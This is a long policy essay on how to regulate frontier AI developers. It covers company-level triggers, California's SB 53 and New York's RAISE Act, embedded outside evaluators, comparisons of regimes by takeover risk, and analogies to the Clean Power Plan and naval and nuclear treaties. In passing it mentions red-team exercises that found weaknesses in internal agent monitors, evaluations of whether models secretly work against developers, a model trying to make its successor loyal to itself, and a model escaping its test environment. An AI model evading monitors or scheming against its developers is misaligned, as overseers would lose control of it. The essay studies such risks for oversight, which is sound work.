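The July attack on Hugging Face resulted partly from how OpenAI ran its tests, and rules about models, compute or uses do not easily cover such choices. Entity-based regulation applies to the developer itself, if it is above a certain size, and can govern how it trains, tests, guards and uses everything it builds.

Ball and Ramakrishnan, who argued for this approach in July 2025, distinguish the feature that brings a company under a law (the trigger) from the duties that follow. For example, a law could cover any company that has trained one very large model, and then impose duties on the whole company.

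### Why model features date quickly

Their main example is OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI released it in September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

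Newer training methods also make compute harder to count. By mid-2025, according to estimates Ball and Ramakrishnan cite, the stages after pretraining took 10% to 20% of a model's training compute, up from about 1%. If a developer pretrains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and the later stages make up 20% of the total, the total is 1.125 × 10^26. The model then crosses a threshold of 10^26 only if the law counts those stages. Legislators would also have to decide whether to count a failed run that the developer restarts, or an experimental technique that added nothing. If a model kept learning from its users, its count would rise every day. If states answered these questions differently, similar laws might cover a model in one state and exempt it in another.

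A law could use dangerous capabilities instead of compute as the trigger. But researchers disagree about how to measure some of the most worrying ones, such as a tendency to deceive, and these may first appear during training, when they are hardest to measure. Such a trigger would also discourage developers from looking for dangerous behaviour, since a company that found it would take on duties that a competitor could avoid by not looking. This incentive is weaker if an outside agency runs the tests, as it could under Amodei's capability gate, but the law still has to specify which developers must submit to them.

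Some dangers do not come from a model's features. A foreign government might steal a poorly guarded algorithm, or an employee might sabotage a laboratory's safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company that owns both a highly capable agent without secret knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model with that knowledge.

### A trigger based on spending

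Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Legislators could choose another figure, count only spending on compute, or add a second test. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models do. Legislators without a technical background can also follow a company's budget more easily than its training methods.

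A spending trigger would also cover the hypothetical company that trains sixty models just below 10^26 FLOP, because the trigger would be based on their total cost.

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) advise legislators to choose thresholds that fit their goals, and to be ready to change what a threshold measures as well as its value. By that standard, a spending trigger suits a law meant to monitor the leading developers, but is much less suited to one meant to catch every dangerous model.

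Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks rather than drug makers. A drug maker's actions do not usually make a drug riskier after it leaves the factory, so a regulator can judge the product. But a failure in a bank's own operations can make a safe product risky overnight. AI developers likewise keep changing their models and safeguards after release, while attackers keep looking for ways around the safeguards.

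Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range of possible duties without recommending particular ones. The lightest would require a company to disclose its riskiest activities. A stricter law could require a plan for managing risks, a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or outside auditors for high-stakes decisions. The strictest would resemble nuclear regulation, with operating licences and continuous inspection.

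They suggest that a company regularly disclose new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in any model it is training, storing or deploying. It would also report major decisions in between. The law would then not need to define what counts as a new model, which the European Commission tries to do with its one-third test for modifications. Somebody would still have to judge which decisions are major and decide how to measure the capabilities.

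The proposal leaves specialised systems, such as those that process insurance claims, to other rules. It also does not cover dangerous models from companies behind the frontier, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they do not have a very good answer to this problem.

### How state laws mix the two approaches

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, combines a model-based trigger with a test of company size. It covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later modifications. A covered developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

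| Duty under SB 53 | Developers | Attaches to |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large | Company |
| Publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model | All covered; large ones add risk assessments | Model |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments for internal use, by default every three months | Large | Company |
| Report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | All covered | Incident involving a covered model |
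| Protect whistleblowers | All covered | Company |

New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, with the same compute and revenue figures. The amended act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has passed its own frontier law, SB 315, which The Decoder groups with the other two as transparency legislation that Anthropic supported.

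California's law applies its compute test before its revenue test. A company with $50 million in revenue and one model above 10^26 operations has to report on the model but does not need a safety framework. A company with billions in revenue and sixty models just below the threshold therefore has no duties under the law. The revenue test also puts a laboratory that raises $5 billion and sells nothing in the category with fewer duties, whereas a spending test would treat it as a major developer. Anthropic's June framework, which accepts high research spending in place of revenue, could cover such a laboratory.

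ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* criticises all the existing laws for not requiring developers to have adequate safety practices. Under SB 53, a large developer has to follow a framework that it writes itself. ARI claims that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years.

### Reports on the whole company

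Anthropic moved towards company-wide reporting in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy for handling severe risks. Earlier versions tied the main risk assessment to each new model. Under version 3.0, Anthropic publishes a risk report covering its models and safeguards together, every three to six months.

METR's reviews of several of these documents reflect the change. In March, METR published a review of a report on the risk of sabotage by one model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its later reviews cover chapters of Anthropic's February and August reports, on subjects such as automated research and misalignment in high-stakes settings.

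A company-wide report can cover unreleased models and the safeguards that several models share. But if the reports are six months apart, a company could finish a model the day after one report and use it for almost half a year before reporting it, unless it also has to report major decisions as they happen.

These reports are arguments, so their value depends on whether someone competent checks them. METR (2026) found that the automated-research section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, but METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its framing and its coarse questions. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked a possible large acceleration of AI research.

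### What outside evaluators can see

A reviewer who sees only the finished report cannot know what the company left out. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

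Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish.

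Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access than it gives METR. SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August report, needs the company's approval to publish. A level of access between SecureBio's and METR's would let an evaluator publish without approval.

The independence of some evaluators is doubtful. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) specifies that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. But the consulting firm Accenture, the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named, has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic will also pay for Accenture's evaluations. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant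 business with the companies they assess. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free use of their models.

METR's November study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models gives some idea of what deep access can produce. The researchers worked with internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed staff, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic's redactions prevented them from publishing more detailed estimates. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the study began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it, so it is weak evidence of how that programme will perform.

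OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research has six people there for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has six weeks to assess how good OpenAI's alignment tests are, and Goodfire is studying what happens inside the models.

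In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi says this falls well short of employee-like access. The projects are short, the evaluators can't see the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which staff they can talk to. None of the four is checking whether the company follows its own safety commitments, although Amodei had put that first among an evaluator's tasks. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, recalled asking colleagues why auditors had to negotiate for small improvements in access when Altman had already promised all of it.

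The terms on publication matter as much. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can independently establish it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose that. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The model behind most of the July attack was one of these internal models, so under the same terms a similar warning might never reach the public.

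OpenAI says the agreements fulfill its part of the White House accord, and thezvi finds that claim plausible. Both OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements are still voluntary, and each company chooses its own evaluators. Amodei's November proposals would make embedded evaluators mandatory, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. ARI wants government examiners to start the work because there is not yet a market of independent private evaluators.

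### Dangerous models from small companies

A spending trigger will miss some dangerous models, and more of them as costs fall. If the cost of reaching a given capability drops by two-thirds a year, a project that costs $1 billion today would cost about $37 million in three years, far too little to bring a new company under the law. The trigger would still cover the leaders but miss companies that could by then match the leaders' earlier models. A company that builds only specialised biology models could escape even sooner, because the sample law counts only research on general-purpose AI.

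Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the leading companies will still create their own risks, and that somebody has to study the most advanced systems in any case. If only a few companies behind the frontier had a dangerous capability, a second entity-based law could cover them. If many did, governments might consider strict limits on who may possess such models, but these limits would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' help. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about investing heavily in defending critical infrastructure.

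By overseeing the leading developers, regulators could at least learn which capabilities will soon be cheap to develop. But this does not stop a small company from releasing a dangerous model, so legislators who worry about that need a model-based rule as well. California's lighter duties for smaller developers are a modest example, although they apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

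### Redrawing the company

A developer might try to avoid the rules by splitting a $1.5 billion research budget equally between two subsidiaries, each below the limit. Courts and regulators have dealt with similar tactics. Banking law treats companies under common control together, and labour law can treat legally separate firms as one employer. Ball and Ramakrishnan think evasion would be especially obvious here because so few companies can claim to be at the frontier. SB 53 already adds affiliates' revenue together.

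Contracts between independent companies are harder to deal with. A developer could buy training data or license a model from an independent partner, and the partner's spending would not count as the developer's. It could also record research spending as product engineering. Either method could get a company just above the limit under it, but not a company that spends many times the limit.

### Would the rules protect large companies?

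In September 2026, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions from antitrust law while lobbying for new regulations. Mondaq reported his warning that people could see this as "moat digging", or established companies making it harder for new ones to compete. Amodei had asked for a narrow exemption so that competitors could coordinate on safety.

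A trigger set at a high level of spending partly addresses this concern, because the costs fall on the largest companies and not on start-ups. Ball and Ramakrishnan count this among its main advantages over model-based triggers.

The trigger could still discourage a company from growing into a serious competitor. A company that spends $990 million a year has no duties under the sample law, but spending another $11 million on research would subject it to all of them. It might limit its spending to avoid this, or sell itself to a larger company that already has a compliance department. Duties that increase in steps would reduce this effect.

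Established companies might also influence the standards to suit themselves, which is one reason ARI wants the government to have the final say over the standards. If an antitrust exemption let companies discuss how fast to develop AI, they could also limit competition in other ways. Congress could regulate large developers without granting that exemption.

### Do good procedures make a model safe?

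A company can have a thorough safety framework, follow it, and still build a model that it cannot control. Monitoring is one procedure that outsiders have tested. In March, METR published the results of a three-week attempt by one of its staff to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. In October, it published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with a Redwood Research employee. Both times, the testers found several previously unknown weaknesses, and an auditor who checked only that the monitoring existed would have missed them.

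Ball and Ramakrishnan would not expect procedures alone to settle the matter. Under their approach, a law can still require tests of individual models as part of a company's wider duties. They also doubt that anyone can certify a model as safe by examining it in isolation, because its safety depends so much on the systems around it.

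## When do two different sets of rules protect equally well?

Anyone who claims that a testing regime and a compute cap protect equally well has to say what they are comparing.

Two sets of rules can be equally protective in at least five senses. They may impose the same legal duties on developers. They may lead AI to reach a given capability level on the same date, or to spend the same time at the levels where mistakes are most dangerous. They may leave the same total risk, meaning the chance of a catastrophe at any point in the period. Or they may reduce risk by the same amount relative to what people give up, such as economic growth or earlier access to medicines. Rules that match on one of these measures can differ widely on the others.

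### Two paths to the same date

Suppose AI passes through two stages. In the lower stage it can do all of a company's programming, and in the upper stage it approaches the level of the best human experts in nearly every field. At full speed each stage lasts nine months. One set of rules triples the length of the lower stage, and the other triples the length of the upper stage. Both delay expert-level AI from month 18 to month 36, so they protect equally well if protection is measured by that date.

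Their total risk depends on where the danger comes from. It may come from haste, because people build the next system before they understand the last one. Suppose that rushing through the lower stage in nine months carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, rushing through the upper stage carries 40%, and tripling the time cuts either risk to a third. The danger may instead come from exposure, because somebody could steal or misuse a dangerous model in any month it exists. In that case, suppose the risk is 0.2% a month in the lower stage and 1% a month in the upper stage. All these figures are invented.

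| | Slow early | Slow late |
|---|---|---|
| Months in the lower stage | 27 | 9 |
| Months in the upper stage | 9 | 27 |
| Expert-level AI arrives | Month 36 | Month 36 |
| Total risk by then if danger comes from haste | 42% | 22% |
| Total risk by then if danger comes from exposure | 13% | 25% |

The ranking reverses, so "time spent at dangerous levels" is an ambiguous measure. More time is good if researchers use it to prepare and bad if it mainly gives thieves longer to work.

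The two regimes also differ in how much protection they give for the delay they cause. If haste is the problem, the risk at full speed is 46%. An 18-month delay lowers that risk by 4 percentage points if the slowing comes early and by 24 if it comes late. Slowing early also makes customers wait until month 27 for models they would otherwise have had in month 9.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, mainly argues against haste. He says developers need enough time at each stage to make sure that the systems they build in the next stage will not destroy humanity. He expects AI to do much of this safety work eventually, but thinks the amount of time will still matter then. His argument is a good reason to count the time at each stage as well as the final date, but it includes no estimate of how much a month is worth at any stage.

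### A fixed share or a nine-month wait

The AI Futures Project compared two of its own proposals, a nine-month rule and a 5% allocation rule, and projected that more of the slowdown would come at high capability levels under the nine-month rule. It applied the allocation rule from a milestone it calls Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up AI. It used the median estimates of two of its members as baselines.

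A simple calculation suggests why the allocation rule gains most of its time early. If AI speeds up its own development, later stages are shorter than earlier ones. Suppose three successive stages would take 12, 4 and 2 months at full speed. A rule that halves the speed throughout would double the length of each stage, so 12 of the 18 added months would fall in the first. The nine-month rule instead takes away the help of the newest models, which matters little while AI contributes little to research.

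The group prefers late time because the risks are greater then and AI can do more of the safety work. In the table's terms, the group thinks haste matters more than exposure.

It acknowledges that if a company guards its models badly, spending longer at lower capability levels might be better, because competitors then have less to steal or copy. Starting a slowdown before Automated Coder would also allow more time before that milestone, but leave somewhat less after it. Whether this helps depends on where the risk is concentrated, and the group's members disagree about whether aggressive slowing today would be clearly good or roughly neutral.

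A reader of the AI Futures Project's post also raised the concern that under the nine-month rule, capability might build up without real-world feedback on how well the models behave. Without that feedback, each month of waiting would be less useful. Public releases during the wait would supply some, but they would not show how a model behaves when it does AI research, which is the use that worries the group most.

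A government could adjust the 5% until both regimes reached expert-level AI in the same month. The group would still prefer the nine-month rule, other things being equal, because more of its delay would come late. Someone worried mostly about theft might prefer the allocation rule. Neither the shared date nor a better forecasting model would settle the disagreement, because the two sides value the time differently.

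### A ceiling on total risk

Comparing rules by total risk avoids this problem, at least in theory. Total risk measures haste and exposure in the same unit, and it applies to both a compute cap and a testing regime. The AI Futures Project's ceiling of about 1% a month is the most concrete proposal of this kind.

The group derives the figure from an example. It supposes that, at full speed, AI would take 1.5 years to get from Automated Coder to a system that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over. The risk ceiling might reduce that chance to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The group says this works out to an average of roughly 1% a month for three leading companies.

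The arithmetic works if each of the three companies runs a 1% risk of takeover every month for 17 months. That makes 51 company-months, and if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one takeover is 1 − 0.99^51, or about 40%. For comparison, a 75% risk over 18 months at full speed is about 2.5% per company per month.

But the group expects the full-speed version to last almost exactly 17 months, and the regime is supposed to give people more time. If three companies each ran a 1% monthly risk for 30 months, the total risk would be 1 − 0.99^90, or about 60%. To keep the total at 40% over 30 months, the average monthly risk per company would have to fall to about 0.57%. The number of companies matters just as much as the duration. With six companies at 1% a month for 17 months, the total is about 64%.

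A monthly ceiling for each company does not determine the total risk, so two regimes could have identical ceilings and very different chances of catastrophe. A regulator that cared about the total would need something more like a shared budget that shrinks as companies use it, and would have to decide what to do when a new company asks for a share. The group's 1% is an average, and the group would set the maximum higher because the early months are probably safer than the later ones.

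Nobody considers the 40% level acceptable, either. One option the group gives is to set the target at whatever the United States could achieve alone if other countries did not regulate adequately, then tighten or relax it depending on what China does. A regime that met this target would be doing as well as it could in the circumstances, but it might still be unsafe.

### Who would estimate the risk?

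Under the proposal, the government would appoint several outside assessors and give them the same access as employees at each company. Each assessor would estimate the risk for a specific future period. The government would then take a weighted average of the estimates, using the same weights for every company.

Assessors would have to forecast the risk of an AI takeover, because they can't wait for takeovers to happen and measure how often they do. They would need to judge how fast AI will improve, how hard it is to control, and whether a company would follow its own emergency plans. Reasonable people disagree widely about the first two.

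Estimates of takeover risk may also refer to different events. A late definition of takeover might be that more than a billion people are dead, while an early one might be that a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centre. The AI Futures Project prefers early definitions because governments may no longer be able to intervene by the time a late one is met, but it concedes that early definitions are vague and may be harder to agree on.

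Averaging hides such disagreements without resolving them. If three assessors with equal weights put a company's monthly risk at 0.1%, 0.4% and 2.5%, the average is 1% and the company just passes. If the most worried assessor is replaced by another who says 0.4%, the average drops to 0.3%, although the company has changed nothing. One panel's estimates might still rank two regimes correctly even if they are all too low, but comparing estimates from two different panels is much less informative.

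Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, looked at how other industries use risk limits. British nuclear regulators treat a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. They conclude that AI risk estimates are still too unreliable for a strict rule, and that a risk limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. They recommend that companies choose an acceptable level of risk, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds. American nuclear regulators similarly use risk limits to decide which safety measures are adequate.

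For now, estimates of total risk seem best used to identify regimes that are far too weak. They cannot establish that a compute cap and a capability gate are equally safe, because assessors will usually disagree about the risk by more than the two regimes differ.

### Best in principle, easier to abuse

The AI Futures Project still considers a risk limit the best regime if a government can run it well. Suppose a company catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself. Slowing down would probably help, but the company should withdraw the model until it has a remedy. Under a compute limit, the company gets no credit for doing so. Under a risk limit, withdrawing the model lowers the company's estimated risk, as would paying for better monitoring or giving a named person the authority to shut a model down. A company with strong evidence of safety could also move faster under a risk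 limit, which would make capable systems available for safety research sooner.

The same flexibility leaves room for political abuse, which would be harder to prove than cheating on a compute limit. If an official took a bribe to overlook a hidden training run, an investigator might still find the run. But if an assessor puts a disfavoured company's risk at 1.5% instead of 0.8%, nobody can prove bias. The group also worries that a monthly limit would reward companies for keeping near-term risk low without encouraging long-term safety research, and that a badly run version could displace simpler rules that are harder to game.

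### Counting the cost

The Institute for Progress judges policies largely by the burden they would impose if the danger turns out to be small. It wants near-term measures to target only serious and irreversible harms, to slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and to impose little burden or be useful even if automated research never becomes dangerous. It also wants to avoid putting cautious companies at a disadvantage. By these criteria, if two sets of rules have the same effect on risk but one also keeps hospitals from using AI, the other is better.

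Cost is a sensible way to choose between regimes that are both safe enough, but it is a poor measure of protection on its own. In the two-path example, a rule that cut the risk from 46% to 45% at almost no cost would reduce risk more per unit of cost than either slowdown, yet it would leave nearly all of the risk.

The rules' drawbacks are also hard to add up. Carlsmith's list includes the concentration of power in whoever controls AI development, the possibility of losing ground to authoritarian governments, and political backlash against badly designed restrictions. Koessler and colleagues note that someone must decide how to weigh harms against benefits and how much to spend on reducing a risk, so two governments could agree on every estimate and still disagree about which set of rules is better.

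### How the Clean Power Plan turned a rate into a cap

Regulators have tried before to convert one kind of limit into another. In 2014 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed limits on carbon dioxide (CO2) from existing power plants, and in August 2015 it issued the final version, the Clean Power Plan. It expected the plan to cut the power sector's emissions to 32% below their 2005 level by 2030.

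The proposal gave each state a rate, in pounds of CO2 per megawatt-hour (MWh) of electricity. Some states wanted a cap on total emissions instead. Emissions can rise with electricity demand under a rate but not under a cap. The agency therefore had to assume how much electricity the plants would produce to work out which cap matched which rate.

EPA's *Translation of the Clean Power Plan Emission Rate-Based CO2 Goals* (2014) converts Ohio's emission rate into a yearly total. The agency started with 110.5 million MWh, the state's fossil-fuel output in 2012 including plants under construction. It subtracted the output that new renewables and energy savings would replace. It then added all the renewable output and the savings, because the rate counted both, for a total of 113.3 million MWh. Multiplying that by Ohio's rate of 1,338 pounds of CO2 per MWh gives 68.8 million metric tons a year.

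That figure covers only existing plants. To include new ones, the agency used a demand forecast from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics office. The forecast growth of 0.45% a year would increase Ohio's electricity sales by 7.9% between 2012 and 2029, which raised the cap to 75.1 million tons. With growth of 1% a year, the same calculation would have given a cap of about 85.7 million tons. In *EPA’s Proposed Clean Power Plan*, a report for Congress, Ramseur (2015) warned that the caps might be less strict than the rates in some states.

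EPA's *CO2 Emission Performance Rate and Goal Computation Technical Support Document* (2015) explains that the agency changed the method for the final rule. It set national rates of 1,305 pounds of CO2 per MWh for coal and other steam plants and 771 for efficient gas plants, then averaged them according to each state's 2012 mix. Arizona's rate was 1,031. Multiplying that by the state's 2012 output of 52.2 million MWh gives 26.9 million short tons.

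But a plant under a rate limit can emit more if it buys new clean power. For each MWh it buys, it can generate another MWh at twice the permitted rate, because the two average out. The agency therefore added 3.3 million tons to Arizona's cap, bringing it to about 30.2 million. It assumed that plants would use this extra room, citing their past performance and expected demand. States that wanted to cover new plants could add a further amount to their caps, which EPA's *New Source Complements to Mass Goals* (2015) based on estimated growth in demand since 2012.

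Arizona's cap and rate are thus equally strict only if the output counted under the rule is about 58.5 million MWh. If output were 20% lower, plants could emit 1,289 pounds per MWh and still meet the cap, which is 25% more than the rate allows. If it were 20% higher, they could emit only 859 pounds per MWh. EPA's *Technical Summary for States* nonetheless describes the two goals as equivalent. *Caught Short*, by the law firm Van Ness Feldman, explains that many of those affected had asked for a formal decision, so the final rule supplied "legally equivalent" caps that a state could simply adopt.

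### What happened to emissions

The Clean Power Plan's two kinds of goal were never tested against each other. The Supreme Court suspended the plan, and the Environmental Protection Agency repealed it in 2019 after deciding that the plan exceeded the agency's powers under the Clean Air Act.

Power-sector emissions fell even without the Clean Power Plan. In May 2015, the EIA expected them to stay at around 2,300 million metric tons a year until 2040 if there was no plan, according to Power Magazine's *Clean Power Plan Will Cut CO2 Emissions to 1980s Levels, Says EIA*. The Environmental Integrity Project calculated in *Power Plant CO2 Pollution Fell 38 Percent from 2005 to 2020* that emissions in 2020 were 38% below their 2005 level, or about 1,500 million tons based on the EIA's 2005 figure of 2,416 million. The power sector had therefore passed the plan's target ten years early.

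US power-sector CO2 emissions were falling well before the pandemic reduced electricity use in 2020. They were already down 28% in 2017, which the EIA attributed to slower growth in demand and a change in fuels, according to Daily Energy Insider's *US power’s CO2 emissions at lowest level since 1987*. In January 2017, the EPA had acknowledged in *Power Sector Trends* that much of the planned reduction would happen under business as usual.

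The effect differed from state to state. Bipartisan Policy Center's *Tracking Power Sector Changes in the Years Since the Clean Power Plan* found that at least 13 states had met their final caps by 2016, 14 years early, while emissions had risen since 2012 in eight others. In those 13 states, the final cap would have required no further cut unless emissions rose again. How much a rule protects depends on what would have happened without it, which the official forecast got badly wrong in this case.

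### What carries over to AI, and what does not

The conversion problem is the same for compute. Limiting capability research to 5% of compute resembles a rate, and limiting it to a fixed number of FLOP resembles a cap. If the hypothetical company's total compute starts at 10^28 FLOP a year and grows 2.5-fold annually, the 5% rule permits 4.9 × 10^27 FLOP of capability research over three years. A fixed cap of 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP a year permits about the same amount. But if compute grows only 1.5-fold a year, the 5% rule permits 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP in total and the cap permits twice that. Even if the forecast of 2.5-fold growth is correct, the cap allows more than three times as much research as the 5% rule in the first year and about half as much in the third.

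Beyond that the analogy fails, mostly in ways that make the problem harder for AI. A ton of CO2 warms the planet by the same amount whichever plant emits it, so the agency could measure the harm fairly by comparing two rules in tons. The danger of a FLOP depends on whether it goes into, say, a weather model or a system that can break into power stations, and the same FLOP produces more capability as algorithms improve.

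Errors in AI rules can also do more harm and be harder to detect. If a state's emissions cap turns out 10% too loose, the extra damage is limited, and the government can tighten the cap later. A compute limit that is 10% too loose may do no harm at all, or it may permit the one system that nobody can control, and tightening the limit afterward would not undo that. Although the EIA's forecast was far off, power companies report their output and emissions, so everyone could see the error within a few years. No instrument measures the risk from an AI company, so a government could believe for years that its compute cap protected as well as another country's testing regime and have no way to check.

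### Equivalence written into law

Lawyers use "equivalent" in a more modest sense. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* (2025), the office may recognise equivalent federal standards. An official can compare the duties in the two texts, namely which incidents a developer must report and how quickly, without estimating risk or forecasting compute.

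New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is plainly stricter than California's usual 15 days, but the scope of the duty is harder to compare. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, amendments to California's bill narrowed certain kinds of critical incident to those that actually cause harm. A federal rule with a slower deadline might also cover near misses, such as a model that gets out of its test environment before staff stop it. Neither rule would then be stricter in every respect, and the office would have to decide whether early reports of fewer incidents protect as well as later reports of more.

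If the office recognised a federal standard, developers could avoid reporting the same incident under two sets of rules. But recognition would not show that the federal system prevents as many accidents as California's, because that depends on who reads the reports, how soon they read them, and what they can order a developer to do.

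## Can countries with different rules judge each other's restraint?

Officials can compare two reporting rules by reading them. But a country that slows its own AI industry will want proof that its rival is giving up as much, and the rival may have chosen a different kind of rule.

China already has a form of model-by-model review. In 2023, Chinese companies held models back for three to six months while regulators wrote rules for generative AI and worked through the first approvals, as Matt Sheehan of Carnegie explained in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. The approvals have since become more like registration, and most of the work is checking political and social content.

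If the United States limited capability research to 5% of each company's compute and asked China to match it, China could answer that its government already tests all its models. American officials would not know whether those tests had ever stopped a dangerous model, and Chinese officials would not know whether American companies were using the other 95% for customers and safety work. Governments faced a similar problem when they tried to limit warships and nuclear weapons.

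### Limits on each ship and on the fleet

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to stop a race to build battleships. They limited each new capital ship (a battleship or battlecruiser) to 35,000 tons and its guns to 16 inches. They also limited the total tonnage of each country's capital ships to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. So the United States could have fifteen ships of the maximum size, and Japan could have nine.

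If the treaty had limited only a fleet's total tonnage, a country could have put its tonnage into a few giant ships that outclassed every rival ship. Limiting only the size of each ship would have let it build as many as it could afford. This second problem arose with cruisers, which the treaty limited to 10,000 tons each without setting a total. Navies built many cruisers close to the limit until the United States, Britain and Japan agreed on cruiser totals in London in 1930. The hypothetical company that trains sixty models just below a compute threshold uses the same loophole.

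The five countries also had to agree on how to weigh a ship. They decided to measure its weight when ready for sea, with crew and ammunition but without fuel, so a navy that sailed long distances would not have to give up guns or armour to carry more fuel. The ratio between the fleets was harder to sustain than this method of measurement. Japan wanted equality with the United States and Britain, gave notice in 1934, and left the treaty at the end of 1936.

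### Unlike weapons under one ceiling

The United States and the Soviet Union had different mixes of land-based missiles, submarine missiles and bombers. The first agreement from their Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), signed in 1972, froze the number of land-based launchers and let each side add submarine launchers, up to a ceiling, if it dismantled older ones. SALT II, signed in 1979, limited each side to a combined total of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers. Each side could choose its own mix, within further limits on missiles with several warheads. The US Senate never ratified SALT II, but both governments said they would respect it.

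START I, signed in 1991, limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, and used a formula to count the warheads. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, even if it could carry a dozen or more bombs. The formula favoured bombers because they take hours to reach their targets and are poorly suited to a surprise attack. The negotiators only had to agree on an exchange rate and be able to count the bombers, without proving that a bomber was exactly as dangerous as one warhead.

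The United States and the Soviet Union also found a way to account for warheads that satellites could not see. A missile with one warhead can look much like a missile with ten. Once a country had tested a type of missile with several warheads, SALT II counted every missile of that type as having several. START I added data exchanges and on-site inspections.

### Can governments count compute or capability the same way?

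Warships and missile silos were large, few in number and slow to build. They had only military uses, and their strength changed slowly. AI chips share some of these features, since a few factories make them and the biggest data centres are hard to hide. A treaty could therefore limit chips much as SALT limited launchers.

It is much harder to determine how chips are used than to count them. A SALT-style rule would treat every large cluster as research compute unless its owner proved otherwise. This would protect against cheating, but it would also count chips that serve hospitals and ordinary businesses.

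Better algorithms would also loosen a limit on chips over time, because the same chips could do more. A naval treaty would have had the same problem if a 35,000-ton battleship could have become as powerful as several such ships while sitting in port.

Capability is closer to what governments care about, but it is even harder to count the way inspectors count missiles. Inspectors can test only the models they know about, and a company can copy a model in minutes. An agreement could still set an exchange rate between different limits, such as delaying every new Chinese model by six months in return for halving American research compute. Each side would then need to check only that the other had kept its own promise. But the rate would soon need revision, and each government would have reason to argue for one that favoured its own companies.

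### Amodei's comparison with SALT

In his September essay, Amodei compared an international speed limit on AI self-improvement to the SALT treaties and called such a limit barely possible, according to the news site Infobae. The limit is the third of his four levels of cooperation with China, which range from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that nobody can measure an AI's rate of self-improvement the way satellites could count missiles. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering questions about recipes. The article points instead to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them.

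This is a strong objection to a limit that governments would check from a distance. It is weaker if inspectors can enter the companies, because they can check company records for when a model finished training and what staff then used it for. START I, which used inspectors, is therefore a better precedent for Amodei's idea than SALT. Amodei stresses that it is difficult to verify that authoritarian governments comply.

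### How far behind is China?

Until they have such an agreement, American officials have to ask what would happen if only the United States slowed down. In December 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, combined earlier studies to answer that question.

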